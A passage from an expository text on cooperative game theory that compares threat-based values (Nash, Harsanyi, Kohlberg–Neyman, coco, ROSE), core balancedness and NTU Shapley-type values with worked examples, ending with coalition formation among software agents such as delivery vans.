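and player 2 with $\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Player 1 wants it to be large and player 2 wants it to be small, so they choose their threats in a zero-sum game. If $\delta$ is the value of that game, the players get $\tfrac12(s+\delta)$ and $\tfrac12(s-\delta)$.

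In McKinsey's game, suppose player 2 threatens to choose the first outcome. The disagreement point is then (0, −1000), and an agreement adds 1010 to the total. Splitting that gain equally gives the players (505, −495). Player 2 does much better by "threatening" the second outcome. The disagreement point is then (10, 0), which is also the final result because there is nothing left to gain.

A threat can still pay if it hurts the other player more. Kohlberg and Neyman give this example:

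| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Player 1 plays bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Top is always better for player 1, and player 2 then prefers left, so the only Nash equilibrium gives payoffs (1, 5). Switching to bottom would reduce player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 5. The differences $\pi_1-\pi_2$ are −4 and −2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so player 1 threatens bottom. This makes $\delta=0$, and each player gets 3.

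In their second example, bottom and left together pay (−1, 0) instead of (0, 0), so the threat costs player 1 more. Now $\delta=-1$, and the result moves to (2.5, 3.5). The maximin worths don't change, because player 1 can still guarantee 1 by playing top and can still hold player 2 to 0 by playing bottom. Here are the Shapley values under two earlier constructions next to Nash's result:

| Game | Hostile outsiders (maximin) | Self-interested outsiders (gamma) | Variable threats |
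|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's game | (5, 5) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| First example | (3.5, 2.5) | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Second example | (3.5, 2.5) | (1, 5) | (2.5, 3.5) |

More generally, if bottom and left give payoffs $(-c, 0)$, player 1 gets $3-c/2$ when $c$ is at most 4. At $c=4$, carrying out the threat instead of accepting (1, 5) would leave each player 5 worse off. For $c \ge 4$, the threat is useless and the result stays at (1, 5).

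Two players can also have equal guarantees but unequal threats. In an example from the 2017 version of Kohlberg and Neyman's paper, the top row gives payoffs of (2, 1) or (−1, −2) and the bottom row gives (−2, −1) or (1, 2), depending on player 2's choice. Each player can guarantee 0, and together they can get 3, so the maximin worths lead to an equal split. But player 1 can play top and stay 1 ahead of player 2 whatever player 2 does. With variable threats, the result is (2, 1).

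### From two players to many

Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to larger games in 1963. A coalition and its outsiders each act as one player, as in the maximin construction, but they now play for the difference between their totals:

$$\delta(S)=\max_{\sigma_S}\ \min_{\sigma_{N\setminus S}}\ \Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}u_i-\sum_{j\in N\setminus S}u_j\Bigr).$$

Kohlberg and Neyman call $\delta(S)$ the threat power of $S$. By the minimax theorem, $\delta(N\setminus S)=-\delta(S)$. For the grand coalition, $\delta(N)=v(N)$.

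In the emissions game, hostile firms emit two units each if they consider only the harm they do to their opponents. If firms 2 and 3 also consider their own losses, they emit only one unit each. A second unit would give the firm that emits it an extra benefit of 1 and do 3 more in damage to firm 1, but it would do 6 in damage to the pair. Firm 1 still emits two units, because each unit harms its opponents twice as much as it harms firm 1. The payoffs are −6 for firm 1 and −14 for the pair, and the difference gives a single firm a threat power of 8 and a pair a threat power of −8.

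Harsanyi's own procedure for turning these contests into payoffs is complicated. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that it comes down to an average,

$$\gamma_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_{i,k},$$

where $\delta_{i,k}$ is the average threat power of the $k$-player coalitions that include player $i$. They call $\gamma_i$ simply the player's value. In the emissions game, each firm gets $(8-8+0)/3=0$.

The ordinary Shapley value satisfies the same formula with $v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$ in place of $\delta(S)$. This older method therefore subtracts one guarantee from another, even if they require different strategies, while Harsanyi's method uses the difference a coalition can guarantee with a single strategy.

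Symmetry hides the effect on the emissions game, since every method gives each firm 0. Suppose again that each unit of emissions costs firms 1, 2 and 3 respectively 4, 3 and 2:

| Method | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, self-interested outsiders (gamma) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value, hostile outsiders (maximin) | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Average threat power | −4 | 0 | 4 |

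Counting the cost of threats makes firm 3 better off here. Each unit it emits costs the other two firms 7 and itself only 2, so it loses relatively little by carrying out a threat to pollute. Firm 1 suffers most from pollution and would hurt itself badly by polluting in return.

Threat powers are not worths in the usual sense, because a characteristic function must give the empty coalition 0, but $\delta(\emptyset)=-\delta(N)$. The numbers $w(S)=\tfrac12\bigl(\delta(N)+\delta(S)\bigr)$ avoid this problem and have $\gamma$ as their Shapley value. In the original emissions game, they give a single firm 4, although it could get at most 2 even if both other firms chose their emissions to suit it. They also give a pair −4, so they are not superadditive. An analyst can use these numbers to measure bargaining positions, but not to find what a coalition would get if it left, which is what the core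 requires.

### The axiom that separates the methods

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that their value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Four are Shapley's, restated for strategic games. Additivity, for instance, now applies to two unrelated games that the players play side by side.

The fifth condition, balanced threats, is new. It requires that every player get 0 if $\delta(S)=0$ for every coalition $S$, including the grand coalition. Kohlberg and Neyman also prove that each player's value is at least what the player can guarantee alone.

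If we keep the first four conditions and replace the fifth with balanced security levels, we get the Shapley value of the maximin function. Balanced security levels requires that everybody get 0 if $v(S)=v(N\setminus S)$ for every coalition $S$. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which fifth condition we accept.

In a small test game, player 1 can either do nothing, for payoffs of (0, 0), or burn 5 of each player's money, for payoffs of (−5, −5). The difference between the players' payoffs is 0 either way, so balanced threats requires a value of (0, 0). The maximin worths are 0 for player 1, −5 for player 2 and 0 for the two together, and their Shapley value is (2.5, −2.5). Player 2 would therefore pay player 1 2.5 to prevent an act that would hurt both equally. Balanced threats seems the better principle here, unless player 1 can show that he would burn the money.

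### Officials and cartels

Kohlberg and Neyman use the value to estimate how much an official could collect in bribes. Suppose that $n$ people each have a project worth 1, and that one official must approve all the projects or none. The official's payoff is 0 either way. When $n$ is large, the official's value is about a quarter of the total. If two officials must both approve, they can expect about 42 percent between them. If either can approve alone, they can expect about 8 percent between them.

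The maximin method gives a single official half of the total, even if a refusal exposes the official to a heavy fine, because the official can always avoid the fine by approving. Under the newer method, the official's share depends on the fine. If a refusal costs the official a fraction $c$ of the output it destroys, the share falls from $\tfrac14$ to $(1-c)^2/4$, so a fine worth half of the lost output cuts it to $\tfrac1{16}$. This is a strong reason for anyone who designs penalties for corruption to prefer the newer method.

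A cartel of firms with different costs gives a similar contrast. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total output of two firms, and the unit cost is 0 for firm 1 and 4 for firm 2. The cartel earns its maximum profit of 36 when only firm 1 produces. Either firm can flood the market and leave its rival with nothing, so each firm's maximin worth is 0 and its Shapley value is 18. Kohlberg and Neyman call such an equal division "nonsensical", because flooding the market costs more for the firm with the higher unit cost.

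When each firm maximizes its own profit minus the other's, it does best by producing its monopoly output, which is 6 units for firm 1 and 4 for firm 2. The price falls to 2, so firm 1 earns 12 and firm 2 loses 8. Firm 1's threat power is the difference, 20. The values are 28 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2.

### Where the methods agree

In a constant-sum game, the same strategy protects a coalition and does the most harm to the players outside it. The difference between what the coalition and the outsiders can each guarantee themselves therefore equals the threat power, and the two methods give the same value.

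They also agree in pure exchange, where the worst that outsiders can do is refuse to trade. In the grain market, the farmer's threat power is 36 alone, 54 with one baker and 60 with both, so the farmer's value is $(36+54+60)/3=50$. Each baker gets 5, and the ordinary Shapley value gives the same division.

The objection from McKinsey's game therefore matters when players can hurt one another but lose something by doing so, as with pollution, price wars or the power to refuse permits. It does not affect the market games for which economists have most often used characteristic functions.

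### The coco value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai reached Nash's two-player result in 2013 by a different route. They split every pair of payoffs $(a,b)$ into a cooperative part and a competitive part:

$$(a,b)=\Bigl(\frac{a+b}2,\ \frac{a+b}2\Bigr)+\Bigl(\frac{a-b}2,\ \frac{b-a}2\Bigr).$$

In the cooperative part, the players always get the same payoff, so they should choose the outcome where it is highest. The competitive part is a zero-sum game and has a minimax value. The cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, is the sum of the two results. In Kohlberg and Neyman's second example, the cooperative part gives each player 3 and the competitive part gives $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the coco value is (2.5, 3.5), as before. Shapley had already given an equivalent formula in 1984.

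Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from a different set of conditions. One of them, payoff dominance, requires that if one player gets more than the other in every outcome, that player's value should not be lower. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this unreasonable for larger games. For example, suppose an official can approve one of two projects, each worth 6 to its owner, and always gets 0 from the decision itself. No owner ever gets less than the official. Yet the official can threaten each owner with approving the other's project, and Kohlberg and Neyman's formula gives the official 4 and each owner 1.

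The coco value also covers games in which players have private information, where a player's threat may be to stay silent. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, a firm does best if it knows which of two technologies the market will favour and a second firm chooses the same technology. A third firm knows the answer but has no other part in the game. It gets a quarter of the total for sharing what it knows, because the expected total would fall from 4 to 2 without that information. Salamanca objects that the coco value ignores whether players have a reason to share their information truthfully.

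### Rewards for better weapons

All of these methods reward a player who finds a way to hurt others while losing little. Suppose Ben chooses between two outcomes, with payoffs to Ann and Ben of (0, 10) and (4, 6), and Ann has no choices. The coco value is (0, 10). If Ann acquires a device that can destroy 100 of Ben's payoff, whatever he chooses, without reducing her own, the coco value becomes (50, −40). If the device can destroy 200, it becomes (100, −90). Ann gains half of every unit of damage she adds, although the device produces nothing and she never uses it.

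The maximin method gives the same results because the device is free to use. If using it costs Ann $c$, the coco value gives her $c/2$ less, while the maximin method still gives her 50. Counting the cost of threats therefore discourages weapons that are expensive to use, but not cheap ones.

Kohlberg and Neyman list as a desirable property that a player never gains by losing a strategy, which implies that having a new way to threaten others never hurts a player.

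How serious this is depends on what the value is for. To estimate how large a bribe an official could demand, an analyst needs a measure that rises with the harm the official could do. The analyst can also include legal penalties in the payoffs or leave out actions that the law effectively prevents. But adopting the coco value as a rule for dividing gains gives people a reason to invest in threats.

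### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is an attempt to remove that incentive. For two players, it replaces threat power with the amount each could extract by moving first. Player 1 commits to a strategy $x$ and pays player 2 just enough to choose what is best for the two of them together, instead of what is best for player 2. The most that player 1 can keep is

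$$E_1=\max_x\Bigl[\max_y\,(u_1+u_2)(x,y)-\max_y\,u_2(x,y)\Bigr].$$

$E_2$ is the same with the roles reversed, and player 1's ROSE value is $\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12(E_1-E_2)$. If Ann uses her device, both terms in the brackets fall by 100, so the device cannot raise $E_1$. The ROSE value is (0, 10) with or without the device. In McKinsey's game it is (10, 0), and in Kohlberg and Neyman's first two examples it is (1, 5), the same as with self-interested outsiders.

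The protection is incomplete, because a conditional threat can still benefit the player who makes it under ROSE. Suppose that Ann's device instead destroys 100 of Ben's payoff only if he chooses (0, 10). If she commits to using it, Ben's best choice is (4, 6), so $E_1$ rises from 0 to 4 and the ROSE value becomes (2, 8). The coco value becomes (4, 6). Under ROSE, Ann gains nothing more by making the damage larger than necessary.

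ROSE can also give nothing to a player who has something useful to offer. Ben has a loaf of bread that is worth 6 to Ann and nothing to him, and he can give it to her or throw it away. The coco value gives them 3 each. The ROSE value is 6 for Ann and 0 for Ben, because throwing the loaf away counts for no more than any other threat. If the game also lets each of them commit to a price, the ROSE value is 3 each. An analyst who uses ROSE therefore has to be careful about how they model a sale.

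In games where one player acts and the other can only pay, ROSE is provably the only rule with a short list of reasonable properties, including immunity to free devices like Ann's first one. No equally convincing proof exists for two-player games in general.

With more players, the obvious method is to compute a two-player ROSE value for each coalition against its outsiders and then average as before. This can give a player less than they could guarantee alone. Suppose nine people's large payoffs depend on the consent of a tenth, who would lose 1 by giving it. The tenth player can guarantee 0 by refusing, but the averaging gives them −0.8. In most orders of joining, the loss from consenting moves from the opponents to the coalition when the tenth player joins, and the formula counts it against the tenth player.

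The full definition of ROSE therefore has all the players commit one after another in a random order, and averages the results over all orders. Every player then gets at least what he or she can guarantee alone. But the amount a group can extract depends on the positions of its members and the outsiders in the order, so the method has no single number $v(S)$ for a coalition.

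## How do the two forms change which agreements are stable and fair?

Kaneko and Wooders compare their majority-vote game with and without side payments. Three voters choose between $x$, which pays them 10, 10 and 0, and $y$, which pays them 0, 0 and 15. The voters value money linearly in both versions, so the only difference is whether they may pay one another.

### Buying votes

Suppose first that they may. A pair's worth is then its maximum joint payoff, which is 20 for voters 1 and 2 and 15 for either pair that includes voter 3. A single voter's worth is a guarantee, here 0. One definition covers both cases:

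$$v(S)=\begin{cases}\max_{z\in\{x,y\}}\sum_{i\in S}u_i(z) & \text{if } |S|>n/2,\\[2pt] \min_{z\in\{x,y\}}\sum_{i\in S}u_i(z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All three voters together have 20. A division $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$ is in the core only if

$$a_1+a_2\ge 20,\qquad a_1+a_3\ge 15,\qquad a_2+a_3\ge 15.$$

The pairs' demands sum to 50. Each voter belongs to two pairs, so any division of 20 gives the pairs a combined total of at most 40, and the core is empty.

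Whatever the voters agree, some pair can do better, so the voters would keep outbidding one another. If voters 1 and 2 agree on $x$, voter 3 can offer voter 1 a payment of 12 to vote for $y$, which gives payoffs of (12, 0, 3). Voter 2 can then win voter 1 back to $x$ with a payment of 3, which gives (13, 7, 0). Voter 3 can respond by offering voter 2 a payment of 8 to vote for $y$.

Now suppose payments are illegal. Option $x$ gives voters 1 and 2 the most either can get, so neither has a reason to join voter 3. Option $y$ is unstable because voters 1 and 2 would replace it with $x$. Only $x$ is in the core. Lotteries do not change this, because voters 1 and 2 both prefer $x$ for certain to any lottery that includes $y$.

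The ban on buying votes makes a stable outcome possible but leaves voter 3 worse off. With payments, the Shapley value is (7.5, 7.5, 5). The nucleolus, another rule for dividing a total, makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It gives about (8.3, 8.3, 3.3), which leaves every pair 3.3 short of its worth. Kaneko and Wooders doubt that comparing the shortfalls of different coalitions is meaningful, because $v(S)$ was meant only to describe what $S$ can reach.

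An agreement can be stable even when voters can pay each other. If $y$ were worth at most 10 to voter 3, voter 3 could not afford to outbid $x$, and (10, 10, 0) would be the only point in the core. Kaneko proved in 1975 that the core of a majority vote with payments is nonempty only if the same option gives every majority its highest total. The voters then choose that option and make no payments.

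### Balanced coalitions

The part-time test, which the three towns passed and the three-party parliament failed, has an exact form. Let $w_S\ge 0$ be the share of their time that the members of $S$ spend working in that coalition. A collection of coalitions is balanced if some choice of weights uses up every player's time exactly:

$$\sum_{S\ni i} w_S=1\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

The three pairs that three players can form are balanced when each pair has a weight of 1/2. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gives a less obvious example with four players. Player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the other three, who spend their remaining two thirds together.

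Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently proved in the 1960s that a TU game has a nonempty core if and only if

$$\sum_S w_S\,v(S)\le v(N)\quad\text{for all balanced weights.}$$

One direction takes a single line. If $a$ is in the core, every coalition gets at least its worth, so

$$\sum_S w_S\,v(S)\ \le\ \sum_S w_S\sum_{i\in S}a_i\ =\ \sum_{i\in N}a_i\ =\ v(N).$$

The other direction follows from linear programming duality. Finding the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition $S$ at least $v(S)$ is a linear program. Its dual maximises $\sum_S w_S v(S)$ over balanced weights and has the same optimal value. If that value is at most $v(N)$, then $v(N)$ is enough to give every coalition this much.

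Only balanced collections that contain no smaller balanced collection need testing. With three players and superadditive worths, this leaves just the collection of all three pairs. In the vote, their weighted sum is $\tfrac12(20+15+15)=25$, which exceeds 20.

Without transferable utility, payoffs cannot be added up in this way, so Scarf (1967), in *The Core of an N Person Game*, replaced the inequality with a condition on payoff vectors. A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection, the grand coalition can reach any payoff vector that each coalition in the collection can reach for its own members. The weights only determine which collections are balanced. Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a nonempty core.

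The vote without payments passes the test. Suppose each of the three pairs can achieve its own members' payoffs in some vector. If the vector gives voter 3 more than 0, the pairs that include voter 3 must rely on $y$. The vector then gives voters 1 and 2 at most 0, so $y$ gives all three voters at least their payoffs in the vector. If the vector gives voter 3 no more than 0, $x$ gives all three voters at least those payoffs.

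Goldberg (2009), a computer scientist who blogged about his attempt to understand Scarf's theorem, warns readers not to confuse the two definitions of a balanced game. They agree when a TU game is written in NTU form. But in the wider class of NTU games, Scarf's condition is sufficient for a nonempty core and not necessary. A game from Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, shows why. A player alone gets 0, and each pair can reach one pair of payoffs, or anything worse:

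| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The grand coalition of all three players can only choose which pair forms, possibly by lottery, and the player left out gets 0. Every pair can reach its part of the vector (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), but the grand coalition cannot reach the whole vector, because it totals 1.3 and the players' payoffs never add up to more than 1. The game therefore fails Scarf's test. Yet (0.5, 0.5, 0) is in the core, since players 1 and 2 would each lose by leaving with player 3.

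If the players could transfer utility, every pair and the grand coalition would each be worth 1. The three-party parliament has the same worths, so the core would be empty here too.

### Markets, and the shape of the core

Scarf's test is most useful in markets. Shapley proves that an exchange economy passes it if each trader's utility is quasi-concave, which here means that an average of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. Suppose every coalition in a balanced collection can achieve its part of a payoff vector by redistributing its members' goods. Each trader can then be given the average of the bundles he or she would receive in these coalitions, weighted by $w_S$. By quasi-concavity, this average bundle gives the trader at least the payoff in the vector. With these weights, each trader's original goods are used exactly once, so the average bundles add up to what the traders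 own. Markets of this kind thus have a nonempty core even if the traders' utilities are far from linear in money.

What differs is the shape of the core. Kalai notes that it is always convex in TU games, but that in NTU games it may even fall into separate pieces. The emissions game, with outsiders who act separately in their own interest, illustrates the loss of convexity. With payments, the core contains every division of 0 that gives each firm between −4 and 6. Without payments, an outcome is efficient only if the same firm does all the emitting, one unit with some probability $q$, while the other two emit nothing. If firm 1 is the emitter, the payoffs are

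$$(2q,\,-3q,\,-3q).$$

All these outcomes are in the core. Firm 1 gets more than it could in any smaller coalition. Firms 2 and 3 each get at least −3, and they cannot both get more than −3 by leaving together. The core therefore consists of three line segments, one for each firm, which meet at (0, 0, 0). The midpoint of (2, −3, −3) and (−3, 2, −3) is (−0.5, −0.5, −3), which is worse for all three firms than emitting nothing.

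### Shapley's method for dividing without transfers

The Shapley value averages what a player adds to a coalition's total, so it needs totals. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, whose published version appeared in 1969, describes how to create them. Choose a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for each player, and pretend that the players can transfer weighted utility. The worth of a coalition is then

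$$v_\lambda(S)=\max\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i x_i:\ x\in V(S)\Bigr\}.$$

The Shapley value of this TU game gives each player a share, and dividing that share by $\lambda_i$ converts it back to the original units. If the grand coalition can reach the resulting payoff vector without transfers, that vector is a value of the NTU game. If not, one tries other weights.

In the vote, suppose all three weights are 1. The Shapley value is (7.5, 7.5, 5), as before. Without payments, the voters would have to choose $x$ with probability 3/4 to give voters 1 and 2 7.5 each. That would leave voter 3 with only 3.75 instead of 5, so these weights fail.

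If voter 3 instead has a weight of 4/3, option $y$ has a weighted worth of $15\cdot\tfrac43=20$ to voter 3. Every pair of voters then has a weighted worth of 20, as do all three together, so each voter's weighted share is $20/3$. In the original units, the payoffs are $(20/3, 20/3, 5)$, which a lottery achieves by choosing $x$ with probability 2/3 and $y$ with probability 1/3. These payoffs are the NTU Shapley value of the vote.

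For two players, the method always gives Nash's bargaining solution. Shapley proved that suitable weights exist under fairly general conditions, though he allowed some of them to be zero. Kaneko and Wooders point out that different weights can lead to different values of the same game.

### Two objections

The lottery is a strange recommendation for the vote, because voters 1 and 2 both prefer $x$ to the lottery and can pass $x$ without voter 3. Roth used a game with the same structure to argue that the method conflicts with the assumption that players are rational.

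Players 1 and 2 can get 0.5 each by forming a pair. Neither can get more than 0.3 by pairing with player 3, who then gets 0.7, so players 1 and 2 should choose each other. But the Shapley NTU value also accepts a division that gives all three players 1/3. When the players' utilities are weighted equally, each pair is worth 1 and so is the grand coalition, which makes the Shapley value 1/3 for each player. The division is accepted because the players can reach it without transfers, in expectation, if players 1 and 2 pair with probability 11/21 and each of the other two pairs forms with probability 5/21.

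The answer is still 1/3 each if we replace 0.3 and 0.7 with $p$ and $1-p$, for any positive $p$ below 1/2. This holds even when $p$ is so small that player 3 can offer the others almost nothing.

The method's flaw is that it checks feasibility only for the grand coalition. It counts players 1 and 3 as a pair worth 1, which they could share in any way if utility were transferable. Player 3 could then keep 0.4 and give 0.6 to player 1, which is more than player 1 would get from an equal split with player 2. In the actual game, player 3 can give player 1 at most 0.3.

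Wayne Shafer raised a related objection in 1980, using markets. In a simple version, person 1 owns one unit of a first good and person 2 owns one unit of a second good. Both care only about matched pairs, so their utility is the smaller of their two quantities. Person 3 owns nothing, and gets a utility of 1/2 from each unit of either good. With equal weights, the worths are

$$v(\{1,2\})=1,\qquad v(\{1,3\})=v(\{2,3\})=\tfrac12,\qquad v(N)=1,$$

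and nobody is worth anything alone. The Shapley value is $(\tfrac5{12},\tfrac5{12},\tfrac16)$. It is feasible, since each person can receive that amount of both goods. Person 3 thus receives a sixth of everything in exchange for nothing.

This would make sense with transferable utility, because person 1 could then sell to person 3 for a price if person 2 didn't turn up. In this game, however, person 3 has nothing to pay with.

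Two identical people can also receive different treatment. If a fourth person identical to person 3 joins with a weight of 0, the first three keep their shares and the newcomer gets nothing. Shafer had left open whether such unequal treatment could also occur when all the weights are positive, and *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* (Scafuri and Yannelis, 1984) gives an example in which it does. It is hard to read the weights as comparisons of people's utilities if they can differ for people who are exactly alike.

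In *Comments on Roth's Paper*, Harsanyi (1980) replied that cooperative solutions in general often run into such difficulties. He recommended modelling the bargaining itself as a noncooperative game, in which the analyst specifies who can make which offers.

### Aumann's defence

Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defends Shapley's method by deriving it from general principles, several of which are familiar from the Shapley value and Nash's bargaining theory. A value must be efficient, it must not depend on the units in which a player's utility is expressed, and players must share the proceeds equally when only their joint cooperation matters. Additivity, which the Shapley value always satisfies, is required here only where it does not conflict with efficiency.

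Aumann explains the last condition with a coin toss that decides which of two games the players will play. If an agreement is a reasonable compromise in each game, it should still be reasonable before the toss, unless the players can use the uncertainty to make everyone better off.

The most disputed principle is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agreement is a value, it must remain one when other options of the grand coalition disappear. Aumann recalls that after a committee of theorists had chosen one of three possible speakers, he remembered that one of the other two could not have come, and suggested reopening the question. His colleagues laughed and kept their choice, although one of them had recently criticised the principle.

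Aumann proves that only Shapley's method satisfies all these principles and a technical condition. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, other methods are possible, but they can only select from the values Shapley's method allows. The theorem assumes that the set $V(N)$ has no corners, which excludes Roth's game. Rounding off the corners would make the theorem apply and leave the value at 1/3 for each player.

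He also regards a value as a reasonable compromise that an arbitrator might propose, not as an outcome that is itself stable. For this reason, he is not troubled that a game can have several values. He draws a comparison with law, where judges apply different principles to similar cases and reach different results, yet law is, in his words, "multi-valued, not incoherent".

This answers part of the objection. Even with transferable utility, the Shapley value can lie outside the core, as in the market with one buyer and two sellers, so a compromise is not disqualified just because players 1 and 2 could do better on their own. But an arbitrator also needs a reason to give player 3 a third, and player 3 cannot argue, as each party in the parliament can, that it could outbid a rival for a partner.

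Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, argues that a player may accept player 3's offer for fear of being left out. Suppose player 3 approaches player 1 first and offers $p$. If player 1 refuses and waits for player 2, player 3 may reach an agreement with player 2 instead, leaving player 1 with nothing. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will hold out with probability $r$, player 1 expects $r/2$ from waiting and should accept $p$ whenever $r<2p$.

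The strength of this argument depends on $p$. At $p=0.45$, player 1 should accept unless at least 90 percent sure of player 2. The threshold for refusing falls to 60 percent at $p=0.3$ and to 10 percent at $p=0.05$.

Roth (1986) replied that rational players would have no such doubts. Player 2 also does best with player 1, and both know it. If they can talk before committing, Roth seems clearly right about what they will do. Aumann's argument is better suited to players who must respond to offers at once, and then only when $p$ is close to 1/2. Shapley's method gives player 3 a third in every case.

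### Other ways to extend the Shapley value

John Harsanyi's 1963 value is older than Shapley's method and preserves a different feature of the TU case, which is that the Shapley value can be built up from dividends. Each coalition gives its members equal dividends, chosen so that the total dividends from the coalition and all the smaller coalitions within it equal its worth. A player's value is the sum of the dividends that player receives.

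Harsanyi applies this procedure to payoffs that each coalition can actually reach. In Roth's game, players 1 and 2 get a dividend of 0.5 each. Players 1 and 3 must receive equal dividends, and player 1 can get at most 0.3, so both receive 0.3, as do players 2 and 3 for the same reason. The three players' dividends now add up to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 2.2. The grand coalition has only 1 to divide, so its dividend is −0.4 for each player, and the final payoffs are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

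In general, player 3 gets $2p/3$. Roth had criticised both Shapley's and Harsanyi's solutions, but Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". They do in the market above, where the person who owns nothing gets nothing. In Roth's game they only shrink, because player 3's payoff approaches 0 as $p$ does, but at $p=0.3$ players 1 and 2 would still do better alone.

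Like Shapley's method, Harsanyi's uses weights that adjust to each game, so changing the units of a player's utility only rescales that player's payoff. The egalitarian value, which Kalai and Dov Samet proposed in 1985, assigns dividends in the same way but keeps the weights fixed. For two players it equalises their gains, so the result depends on the units. However, it preserves a monotonicity property of the TU Shapley value: if a coalition's possibilities expand and nothing else changes, none of its members loses.

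Nash's solution does not have this property, and neither do the two values that agree with it in two-player games. When Bill and Jack could only barter, Nash's solution gave them gains of 12 and 5. With money, they could still reach every earlier outcome, as well as new ones, but Bill's gain fell to 9. The egalitarian value gives them 6.75 each without money and 9 each with it. But doubling the numbers on Jack's utility scale changes the gains without money to 10.8 for Bill and, in Jack's original units, 5.4 for Jack. The egalitarian value therefore makes sense only if the scales already make the two people's gains comparable.

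Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen preserved yet another feature, which Hart (2003), in *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, sets beside those of Shapley and Harsanyi. In a TU game with $n$ players, the Shapley value $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\varphi_i(N)=\frac1n\Bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})+\sum_{j\ne i}\varphi_i(N\setminus\{j\})\Bigr].$$

If the players arrive in random order, each has a $1/n$ chance of being last and collecting what he or she adds to the total. If someone else is last, the player gets his or her value in the game without that person. Maschler and Owen use the same formula, with weights where necessary, but start from payoffs that the smaller coalitions can reach. In Roth's game, each pair gets the payoffs in the table above, so player 1 gets $\tfrac13(0+0.5+0.3)\approx0.27$. Player 3, whom nobody needs, gets the most, $\tfrac13(0+0.7+0.7)\approx0.47$.

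A game of Owen's reverses the difficulty. Players 1 and 2 can earn 100 together, all of which goes to player 1 at first. Each unit player 1 gives up raises player 2's payoff by only a quarter of a unit. Player 3 is a banker who produces nothing, but can transfer payoff among the three without loss. Only coalitions that include both players 1 and 2 can earn anything.

| Value | Roth's game ($p=0.3$) | Banker game |
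|---|---|---|
| Shapley | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (50, 50, 0) |
| Harsanyi | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (40, 40, 20) |
| Egalitarian | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (40, 40, 20) |
| Maschler–Owen | (0.27, 0.27, 0.47) | (50, 37.5, 12.5) |

Shapley's method gives the banker nothing because it assumes that players 1 and 2 can share 100 freely, although they cannot have 50 each without the banker's help. In Roth's game, the same assumption leads the method to give a useless player a positive payoff.

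Harsanyi's value gives more sensible results in both games, but it also has an odd feature. In Roth's game, it records the payoffs of players 1 and 3 as 0.3 each, although player 3 could have 0.7 without reducing player 1's payoff. None of the four values gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) in this game, so an analyst who expects players 1 and 2 to form a coalition should use the core there.

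## Which form suits a system of artificial agents?

The designer of a system of software agents can often choose the agents' preferences and means of payment, whereas economists have to take people's as given. In this field, an agent is a program that pursues goals without waiting for human instructions. *Tackling the Computational Complexity of Understanding Coalition Formation in Multi-agent Systems* (Dowell, 2010) distinguishes fully cooperative agents, which share a goal and ignore their individual payoffs, from self-interested agents, which each maximise their own payoff.

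The TU form suits cooperative agents. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse cares only about their total output, so no robot has to pay another. The same is true of agents that share a budget or learn from a common reward. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings explain in *Computational Coalition Formation* that the designer of such a system only has to find the best way to split the agents into teams.

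When agents are self-interested, each team must also divide its gains among its members. The TU form still works if the agents can transfer something to one another that each values linearly, but some systems have no way to move money between agents.

### A delivery example

Three vans deliver parcels in the same city. Two vans can save distance by exchanging parcels at a depot, which has room for only one pair a day. The table gives the kilometres each van saves, and a van that works alone saves nothing.

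| Vans | Plan | Lower-numbered van saves | Higher-numbered van saves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Van 1 takes most of van 2's parcels | −10 | 25 | 15 |
| 1 and 2 | Swap a few parcels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Swap a few parcels | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | Swap a few parcels | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If one company owns all three vans, only the last column matters. The pairs are worth 15, 6 and 8, and all three vans together are worth 15. The company chooses the first plan.

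Three separate owners would also choose it if they could pay one another and had the same cost per kilometre. Van 2's owner could pay van 1's owner the cost of driving 16 to 17 kilometres. That would leave van 1 with a gain worth 6 to 7 kilometres and van 2 with one worth 8 to 9, and neither could do better with van 3.

If the owners cannot pay one another, van 1 rejects the first plan. Vans 2 and 3 then do best with each other, so they form a pair and van 1 works alone. The total saving falls from 15 to 8. Vans 1 and 2 cannot avoid this by alternating between their two plans, because any mixture that gives van 2 at least 6 leaves van 1 with a loss. A payment system would save these owners another 7 kilometres a day.

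Payments are harder to arrange when agents serve different users. For example, two scheduling assistants may each score every possible meeting time. A program can add the scores, but the sum describes what the assistants can achieve only if one user can compensate the other for an inconvenient time.

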